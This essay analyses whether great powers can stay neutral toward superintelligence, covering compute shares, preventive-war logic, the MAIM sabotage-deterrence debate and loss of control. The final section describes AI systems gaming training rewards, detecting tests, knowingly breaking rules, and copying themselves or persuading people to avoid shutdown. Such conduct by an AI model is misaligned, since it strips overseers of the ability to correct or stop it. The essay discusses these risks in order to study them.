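# Whether great powers will stay neutral once artificial superintelligence is a credible possibility

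## What it would mean for a great power to stay neutral

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that ASI might be as far above people as people are above frogs. Nobody has built it. The nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and a few researchers think it already exists. The path from AGI to ASI would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. If this happened quickly, a state with a modest lead could gain an overwhelming one before its rivals had adjusted.

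So far, companies have done nearly all the work of building AI. Companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable models from 2025 counted in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One question about neutrality is whether the strongest states can keep leaving this work to companies once their leaders take superintelligence seriously.

### Neutrality and the ways of leaving it

A neutral government treats the most advanced AI as an ordinary commercial technology. It may tax AI firms, enforce consumer law against them and buy their software, but it does not drive, block or restrain the technology for the sake of the state's power or survival. Any departure from this is an assertive policy, of which there are three kinds.

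A government can run or back a national effort to build advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. A government can also block a rival, by sabotage or by denying it the means to build. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes in detail a blocking rule that the US Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre abroad that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s would provide. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) Or a government can restrain development, at home or by agreement with others. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asked for this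 in September 2026, when he called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Only the chip rule is policy, since the other two examples are requests to a government.

Neutrality is hard to judge when a government promotes its own AI industry. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, distinguishes states that want AI as a weapon from states that want it as a source of market power, much as they might want oil. A government that removes regulations and promotes exports so that its firms dominate the world market appears to have commercial aims. If its purpose is national power, it is no longer neutral, even if its effort falls far short of a Manhattan Project.

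### Credible to whom

Here, a possibility is credible once decision-makers judge it likely enough and near enough to act on. Scientists may believe in a technology for years without any government doing anything about it. Outsiders have to infer what leaders believe, and the two obvious clues can both mislead.

The evidence available at the time and leaders' public statements are two clues to how likely leaders think superintelligence is. In September 2026 the two diverged sharply in Washington. Anthropic published figures showing that its model Claude was leading a growing part of the company's own research. In the same week President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Yet Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader can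 deny a technology's dangers while affirming its value, and neither statement shows how likely the leader privately thinks superintelligence is.

Talk of a race may also overstate what governments are doing. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), commentators argue that the word obscures the difference between two strategies, one driven by private investment and the other by state planning. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reached a similar view in August, reasoning that if the Communist Party had merged China's AI projects and prioritized computing power, the news would probably have got out. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay reposted by Kritik Bakış, argues that Beijing's next steps depend partly on how its leaders judge the pace of progress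 and the difficulty of catching up.

Money, orders and secrecy are better signs of what a government believes than speeches, because they require it to give something up. They are still imperfect, since a government may restrict chips because it fears ordinary military AI or wants a trade concession, without considering superintelligence at all. Different parts of a government also hold different beliefs. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the November chip rule, for example, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

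### The two pressures

Two fears might push a state out of neutrality. The first is that a rival will gain a military advantage. Rendall and colleagues describe worries that a superintelligent system could neutralise an opponent's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence good enough to stop every missile. Such a lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could overcome all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. On this view, a neutral government's safety would depend on the goodwill of whoever builds superintelligence first.

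The second fear is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct or stop them. This could harm a state whether a rival or one of its own firms built the system, so a government that stands aside would be trusting every developer in the world to prevent it.

### Which states can act

Only the United States and China can build near the frontier in 2026, and they are far from equal. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) wrote in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new supply reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

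Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power depend on what the analyst counts. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by then, roughly a third of all China's computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese firms also rent foreign capacity, which ChinaTalk puts at a fifth of China's supply and a third of the supply fit for training the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main domestic alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. China therefore depends heavily on chips that Washington can try to withhold.

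The gap in models is narrower. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, with the most coming from OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and on a strict reading all the frontier developers (the companies or state bodies that build the most capable models of their time) are American. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that late in 2026 the best Chinese models scored about as well across dozens of tests as American ones had six and a half months earlier. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) is more favorable to China, putting the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. The two measures are compatible, since a few points on a ranking can take months to make up, but the lag in months is more useful to a government worried about who reaches superintelligence first.

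National shares of computing power also don't show what a state could do by pooling its chips. A single project needs its computing power in one place, but the United States and China both spread theirs among many firms. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which uses somewhat older figures, gives Google about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. If Beijing pooled most of China's chips in one national project, it could rival any American company in computing power, though a similar American project would still be larger.

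Russia, Britain, France and India all have nuclear weapons, but none of them has comparable means in AI. Russia is among the countries under US arms embargo whose companies need a licence to get American AI chips. The draft of the November rule extended that control to computing power rented abroad, according to UA.News's *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*. China is in the same group but has Huawei and a large AI industry to fall back on. Britain and France can buy chips freely enough, but they lack scale. Stanford HAI credits each with one notable model in 2025. It puts public spending on AI contracts from 2013 to 2024 at $1.6 billion in Britain and $320 million in France, compared with $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 alone. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the whole of Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing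 power by 2031. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* counts India among the "middle AI powers" that hope to gain an edge in some part of the supply chain, such as data centres, energy or talent, and so depend less on Washington and Beijing.

These states could still try to block other countries' projects or bargain with them. A nuclear power might threaten to sabotage another state's project, and the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would make such threats a standing deterrent. These states seem unable to build a frontier system of their own, and Forethought, a research group that has sketched a plan for such countries, advises them against trying.

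### Whether smaller powers can avoid taking sides

For a country without frontier AI developers, the pressing choice is which patron to rely on. According to AI Frontiers' commentary, the answer depends on what the United States and China do. If both restrict their best models as military assets, every other country must join one camp and prove it can protect the models it receives. If both treat AI as a product to sell, a middle-sized economy can deal with each of them, as India has tried to do in other fields. The choice is hardest if the United States restricts access while China gives its models away, because a country that adopts the Chinese models may later find that it needed the American ones for its security.

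Forethought is more hopeful about bargaining power. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, and American allies supply the equipment to make them. Forethought advises allies to help the United States stay ahead, demand access to its best AI in return, and maintain a credible threat to supply China instead. This amounts to taking a side while keeping the option to leave. The plan also has an obvious weakness, which Forethought partly concedes. Allied governments are currently far from willing to discuss such a threat, and their leverage shrinks as the American lead grows.

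Events in November 2026 favoured the bleaker view, as four countries lost their supply of Nvidia's AI chips without their governments choosing a camp. The new American rule also required licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. Within two weeks Nvidia had stopped shipping AI chips to the first four, according to a dispatch in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

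### Why the question is now practical

Until recently, AI that improves AI was mostly a hypothesis. Anthropic's prototype index measures it on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area. Anthropic drew the figure from its internal records, so the steep rise probably deserves more weight than the exact percentage.

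An outside estimate is consistent with this. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* because of this estimate. On November 10, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress, meaning a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

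Others in the field put the odds lower. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of that outcome in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation who once led the US government's AI safety institute, put the chance of superintelligence itself within a year at about one in three, according to Head Topics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*.

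The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much slower forecast, from a panel surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at prediction, said 2047. These dates are later partly because the survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI that can do AI research could arrive long before that.

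The rest is real disagreement, and the recent record counts against the panel. Its members expected AI to manage software tasks of three to four hours, with 80% success, by the end of 2026, but a model passed three hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the pace of progress most consistently. Forecasters who expect fast progress have also shifted their estimates. In August, Lifland's group estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the pace in its scenario *AI 2027*, but by November it put the AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of that scenario. A head of government does not need to settle this disagreement, because a one-in-three chance within a year, or even a quarter of that, is the kind of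 risk for which states keep armies.

### Four questions for every case

States have faced alarming technologies before, and we can compare those episodes with this one by asking four questions. The first is when the technology became credible, and to whom. Physicists or engineers may have been convinced years before a president was, and only the later date can explain what the government did. The second is whether the state responded by building, blocking or restraining the technology, by some mixture of these, or by doing nothing. Inaction counts as evidence only if the leaders believed the technology was credible and still stood aside, because a government that had never heard of it was ignorant rather than neutral.

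A state may be moved by fear of a rival, which gives it a reason to build or to block, or by fear of the technology itself, which gives it a reason to restrain. It may also act on one fear while talking about the other. The time it takes to get from belief to decision, and from decision to effect, matters too. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a government that needs three years to respond would be reacting to something that had already happened.

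## The military argument: why a rival's superintelligence would be hard to ignore

The military argument is easiest to follow from the position of a state that is behind. Its rival may soon build superintelligence, and its leaders must decide whether to let that happen. Four premises lead to the conclusion that they could not stand aside:

1. Superintelligence could give the state that controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
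2. A lead may widen once AI automates AI research.
3. Rival leaders can see this coming while they still have time to act.
4. No leader can credibly promise not to use the advantage.

A government that accepts all four premises expects to end up at its rival's mercy, and to be less able to resist the longer it waits. The premises do not settle whether it should build, block or restrain, but any of these would end its neutrality.

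Superintelligence would matter to a military mainly because it would speed up weapons research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) lists missile defence, drones and cyberweapons among the "superweapons" that superintelligence might produce, but argues that the pace of invention matters more than any single weapon. A state with far better AI scientists could keep fielding weapons that its rivals could not counter.

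A small lead could grow for a similar reason. Suppose two countries are six months apart and the leader's AI then makes its research ten times faster. Six months later the leader has gained five years of progress at the old pace, while its rival has gained six months. Hendrycks and Khoja note that most frontier developers are planning for AI that does research by itself, and that governments can't base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

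If both superpowers accept this reasoning and cannot agree to stop, their race has three possible endings. The leader may reach superintelligence and keep control of it, in which case it dominates everyone else. It may reach superintelligence and lose control, which would be a disaster for the winner too. Or a state that is falling behind may attack first and start a war between nuclear powers. War is more likely if the trailing state can follow the leader's progress, because it will then know when it must act or lose. A secret or unexpected breakthrough might leave it no time to attack. This assumes that AI will automate AI research. If progress stalled before that, access to the best AI would no longer outweigh everything else, and the outcome would be much harder to predict.

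### Why the two states might not strike a bargain

War is wasteful, so two rivals can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to. Two states may both want a deal today, but if one of them is growing stronger, it will later have a reason to break the deal, and no higher authority can enforce it. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that the danger is greatest when a large shift in power happens quickly, because the rising state cannot concede enough now to make up for what its rival expects to lose.

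States today have no government above them, a condition scholars call anarchy, and they check one another with armies, alliances and sanctions. Rendall and colleagues warn that if superintelligence gave one state a decisive advantage, hierarchy could replace anarchy. The state at the top would then face none of the pressures that now make governments keep their promises.

In an example with invented numbers, a laggard holds a 0.40 share of influence, which it expects to keep if its rival fails to build superintelligence but to see fall to 0.05 if the rival succeeds. Attacking would stop the rival but reduce the laggard's share by *c*. If the laggard thinks the rival will succeed with probability *q*, waiting gives it an expected share of 0.40 − 0.35*q*, and attacking gives it 0.40 − *c*. It does better to attack if *q* is greater than *c*/0.35.

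If attacking would bring the laggard a loss of 0.20, it attacks once it thinks the rival is more than about 57% likely to succeed. If the loss would be 0.50, which might represent nuclear retaliation, it never attacks, even when it is certain the rival will succeed.

Real attacks can also fail. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, and a failed attack leaves the laggard worse off by *c* than if it had waited, the threshold rises to *c*/(0.35*p*).

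| Cost of attacking | Laggard attacks if *q* exceeds (attack sure to work) | Laggard attacks if *q* exceeds (attack works half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 29% |
| 0.20 | 57% | never attacks |
| 0.50 | never attacks | never attacks |

On these numbers, a low-risk cyberattack can be worth trying even if it works only half the time and the rival will probably fail anyway, but a missile strike that brings nuclear retaliation is never worth it.

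The commitment problem appears when the two sides try to negotiate. Suppose the laggard is sure that the leader will build superintelligence and that an attack would work, with a loss of 0.20. Attacking leaves the laggard with 0.20, so it would prefer a guaranteed share of 0.25, and the leader might gladly offer this to avoid a war. But after building superintelligence, the leader could cut the laggard's share to 0.05 without fear of the consequences. The laggard foresees this, treats the promised 0.25 as worth 0.05, and attacks.

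### What makes an attack more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines how far this logic applies to AGI, a lower threshold than superintelligence. It covers preventive attacks, which a state makes to stop a rival from growing stronger later, rather than pre-emptive attacks, which respond to an attack the state thinks is imminent. Its framework has four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well different preventive measures would work, how much the state would lose by taking them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The example above omits the last variable, which matters because a state that expects to fight anyway, or to face extreme demands once its rival is stronger, has less to lose by attacking early.

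Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the view that attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The risk is higher still if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If they expect AI to spread slowly through armies and economies, as most technologies do, they can hope to catch up and have less reason to fight.

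Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. RAND's published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. The second usefully corrects the usual picture, in which the state that is behind attacks out of desperation. A state that already has AGI can see what the technology is worth and may have new ways to attack, while a state without it has to act on a forecast of its value.

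Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from the study that advisers who convince leaders that powerful AI will transform the world may also be making a preventive attack more likely. He still thinks most people would choose to inform leaders. The same problem applies to the whole military argument, because the beliefs that would lead a government to abandon neutrality would also make it dangerous.

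Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, worries more about the lack of time. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he describes a state that strikes on incomplete information because it believes a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. (Brundage calls this a preemptive war, though by the distinction above it is preventive.) The Cold War powers had years to develop deterrence theory, hotlines and habits of military dialogue, but Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

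### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes turning these dangers into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's project to seize AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a co-founder of the AI company Scale.

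The military argument is that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival controlled it, so no superpower would accept a large disadvantage. AI projects are much easier to attack than to protect. As Hendrycks and Khoja explain, frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. States would therefore have the motive and the means to disable a threatening project, and no state would dare to start one.

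A state trying to sabotage a rival's project would first spy on it. Its hackers could then corrupt the project's training runs, and if that failed, it could attack data centres or the power stations that supply them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a longer series of escalating steps that China might take against the United States, from cyberattacks through deniable sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, to the assassination of researchers and missile strikes. The most severe steps are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the country.

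Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will behave this way by default, and they also recommend that states make the arrangement more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on ways to inspect one another's data centres, and refrain from heavily fortifying them. In terms of the commitment problem, the threat of sabotage would replace a promise that nobody could trust, because it would stop either state from becoming strong enough to break its word.

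The idea of using force to limit AI is slightly older than MAIM. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". In his proposal, force would uphold an existing agreement, whereas MAIM starts with the threat of force, which may lead to an agreement.

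### Nuclear weapons and fast imitation

Critics have attacked both the argument and the remedy. One objection is that nuclear weapons would still protect a state that had lost the AI race. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead before its owner noticed. A government can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks so hackers cannot reach them. Tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers might miss some, leaving dozens of warheads for retaliation. In the numerical example, if nuclear weapons guaranteed the laggard a share of 0.25 instead of 0.05, an attack costing 0.20 would never be worthwhile.

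This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring instant world domination. But nuclear weapons deter invasion and annihilation much better than they deter economic or political decline. Delaney counts China as disempowered if it merely stops being a great power, which could happen with its arsenal intact. A government would also have to trust its deterrent against weapons that nobody had invented. Taking all this into account, Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

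Another objection is that the trailing state could keep up. Wildeford and Delaney observed in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China had stayed about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal an American model. A state that can copy its rival's breakthroughs has less to fear from them. 80,000 Hours estimated that the lag had barely changed by late 2026, which partly supports Wildeford and Delaney's view.

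However, a rival can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. If progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lag now represents as much progress as a one-year lag did before. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the same point about recursive self-improvement, during which systems only a few months apart could have very unequal capabilities. Stealing models would not close the gap completely. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even with identical models, because it has far fewer chips to run them on.

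A government that steals a rival's models, or spends heavily on copying them so that its army does not fall behind, is no longer neutral. The prospect of catching up makes war less likely, but it gives the state a reason to build its own models.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that any state will gain a comprehensive lead. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields. Some problems in biology and strategy are so complex that a much more intelligent system may not do proportionately better at them. A state would also have to test discoveries and manufacture weapons. If Mazarr is right, there will be no single moment when a state could impose hegemony.

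His point about manufacturing is persuasive, because a missile interceptor cannot protect a city until it is built. The argument from small steps is weaker, because many small steps can still produce a large lead if one side takes them much faster. Uneven progress should also not reassure a state if its rival pulls ahead in submarine detection first.

### What leaders would notice

The argument also holds only if leaders recognise the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja think they will, because security agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Delaney agrees that American companies probably couldn't keep their technical secrets from Chinese spies. But reporting what a system does today is easier than predicting how its successors will affect the balance of power. Delaney adds that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts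 that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, Beijing might be taken by surprise even if it is well informed about American AI.

Wildeford and Delaney argue that to risk a war, a leader would need to be very confident both that superintelligence was near and that it would be decisive. Mazarr believes that neither Washington nor Beijing currently thinks in these terms. Most reports of official Chinese views, he says, describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. For now, this is strong evidence against the prediction of sabotage, though it shows only that leaders have not yet accepted these premises.

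Critics disagree with Hendrycks about how long the warning would last. David Abecassis argues that fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months to years. Delaney thinks the military argument needs a transition of that length, because a faster one would leave the lagging power no time to react and a slower one might never give the leader a decisive advantage.

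The political scientist Sarah Kreps, writing in the Perry World House volume, argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when states cannot judge one another's abilities or intentions. Contrary to the usual worry about speed, she thinks rapid progress that everyone could observe would reduce miscalculation, and that AGI itself could help leaders simulate how a crisis might unfold. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which now looks slow, and that states can watch one another's progress reasonably well. But a state that clearly sees its rival about to win would not be reassured, and it would know how long it had left to attack.

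### Promises that outlast victory

The leading state could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to seek dominance, or not to use it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would comfort Russia. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it afterwards, and points out that the country has sometimes pursued regime change abroad.

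Delaney considers one unusual solution, in which the United States would design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that restriction. Later presidents could not then break the promise. But China would need to verify the design of its rival's most secret system, and Washington would have to accept an AI that could overrule it on a matter of war. Delaney suspects that the United States would be reluctant to limit itself so strictly.

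A dominant state might also leave its rivals alone because conquest would not be worth the trouble. Delaney distinguishes being able to win from being able to win with negligible losses. If a few Chinese warheads survived, attacking China would still put American cities at risk, and a war would divert resources from rapid economic growth at home. This makes the worst outcome less likely, but the weaker state would depend on its rival continuing to judge war not worthwhile for as long as the advantage lasted. Of the four premises, the absence of a credible promise seems the hardest to reject.

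### Whether sabotage would work

MAIM faces more objections than the fear behind it. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could rebuild destroyed data centres, move their training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. Computing power is growing so fast that new chips would soon replace many of the destroyed ones, and a government under attack could give all its surviving chips to one developer. An attack might therefore delay a determined rival by a few years at most and persuade it to start the national project that the attacker feared.

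Sabotage could also provoke a much larger war. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in a 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja instead use the same threat to argue that vague threats can deter, since no rival has tested the limit even though nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be. They are right about vague threats, but their example also supports their critics, because if the American threat deters attacks on power grids, it may also deter attacks on data centres.

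The vagueness matters because AI research has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line that no state may cross, but that line could be blurred. According to Anthropic's index, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research within six months. No percentage along the way would have been an obvious trigger for an attack. Delaney replies that the attacks themselves could show where the line is. China would probably begin with minor sabotage, which would leave time for talks before anyone fired a missile.

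Iskander Rehman and other RAND researchers raise a more basic difficulty. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well keep going and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats can still steer a rival away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defence of the more modest aim of slowing and shaping the race without necessarily stopping it.

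Much of the debate concerns how MAIM compares with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks several features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear warning of an attack and near-certain retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would disrupt a dangerous project before its completion, and they compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Mazarr objects that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy.

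In December 2025, Delaney also doubted that China would readily break the norm against missile strikes on civilian AI projects. Three months later, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Neither host country has nuclear weapons, so the attacks are poor evidence of what China would do to America, but they show that a state may target data centres during a conflict.

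Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect disempowerment, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the full sequence that MAIM predicts. These are one analyst's judgments, and the steps are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects America to fight back.

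The remaining 75% includes outcomes in which China does not stay neutral. On the same figures, there is a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States carries on regardless. There is a 28% chance that China expects disempowerment but does not manage or attempt to delay American AI through sabotage, though it might still race, steal or negotiate. China lacks the fear that drives the argument only in the other 30%. MAIM could therefore be a poor prediction even if the military argument is correct and great powers do not stay neutral.

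### Restraint instead of threats

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would gather better intelligence on the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Both would also prepare their societies for accidents, terrorism and attacks involving AI. Preparation is the main part of the plan and includes dispersing, hiding and defending data centres so that no one could expect to destroy them in a first strike. Burdette and Demelash recommend similar protection if AGI depends on very large data centres, to make preventive attacks harder.

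Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a heavily fortified race would cause panic. Leaving a data centre exposed invites attack. Burying it protects against sabotage, but also makes it easier for a country to build superintelligence secretly and without interference, and a rival cannot tell which purpose the site serves. This is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind.

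Mazarr concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan is most plausible if superintelligence arrives as gradually as he expects, because each side could then test the other's good faith many times while the stakes were still small. If one side suddenly pulled ahead, its pledge of restraint would be no more credible than the leader's promise in the numerical example.

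Even this conciliatory plan is not neutral, because it would have a government spy on foreign AI projects, negotiate over them and sustain its own industry for national security. The proposal closest to neutrality is Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against whatever AI-enabled weapons its adversaries produce, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A government that followed this advice could let companies set the pace of AI development, provided it was confident that it could survive the results.

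## The loss-of-control argument: when fear of the technology favours a halt

Even a government that was certain to win the race to superintelligence might want to stop if it feared losing control, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its own country as well as its enemies. The military argument gives a state that is ahead no such reason to stop. Since a rival's accident could be just as dangerous, a government with this fear would have a reason to restrain foreign developers as well as its own.

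The fear rests on the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Rendall and colleagues trace it partly to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for the behaviour its trainers want. The rewards only roughly match that behaviour, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Trainers can see what a system does but not why, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training, so the system might act quite differently in the world. Frontier models can also often detect when someone is testing them. Incidents in 2026, in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them, made the problem less hypothetical.

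A superintelligence could be dangerous without hating people, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and harder to achieve if somebody switches the system off. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, although such AI might still fail to gain power.

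### How the case for racing undermines itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They conclude that a race would still be disastrous, because it could start a war, the winner could lose control of the superintelligence, and a winner that kept control could lose its own political system.

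Katzke and Futerman add that a state racing to build superintelligence has no good way to escape the risk of preventive attack. Its rivals might not attack if they failed to grasp what superintelligence means, but then it would have nobody to race against. It might try to hide its project, but the construction, power use and supply chains would probably give it away. Its rivals might also not attack because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody could risk slowing down for safety. Espionage creates a similar problem, because the leader loses its lead if rivals can steal its work, while preventing theft gives them more reason to attack.

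If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control would be more likely too. Rivals could match or interrupt slow progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, perhaps from AI that improves AI. Safety methods that worked on one system might then fail on a much more capable successor, and developers would have little time to invent new ones.

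It is hard to dispute that an accident would be worse, but less certain that it would be more likely, because AI that speeds up weapons research might also speed up safety research. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in the first place, so their argument shows only that people who expect a decisive advantage should worry about loss of control more than others do.

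A country with a superintelligence would still face a danger at home. Whoever directed the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the country had over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. The United States could therefore lose its democracy by racing to protect it from China. This would not trouble Beijing in the same way, but Chinese leaders would have their own reasons to fear a subordinate with such a weapon.

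In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues distinguished three dangers: a rival may overtake the racing state, the race may trigger a war, or humanity may lose control of AI. Earlier arms races carried the risks of defeat and war, but no earlier weapon could have taken power for itself. Racing makes loss of control more likely by leaving less time for alignment research and drawing money away from it. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on safety. With several competitors, the least cautious may determine the outcome for all of them.

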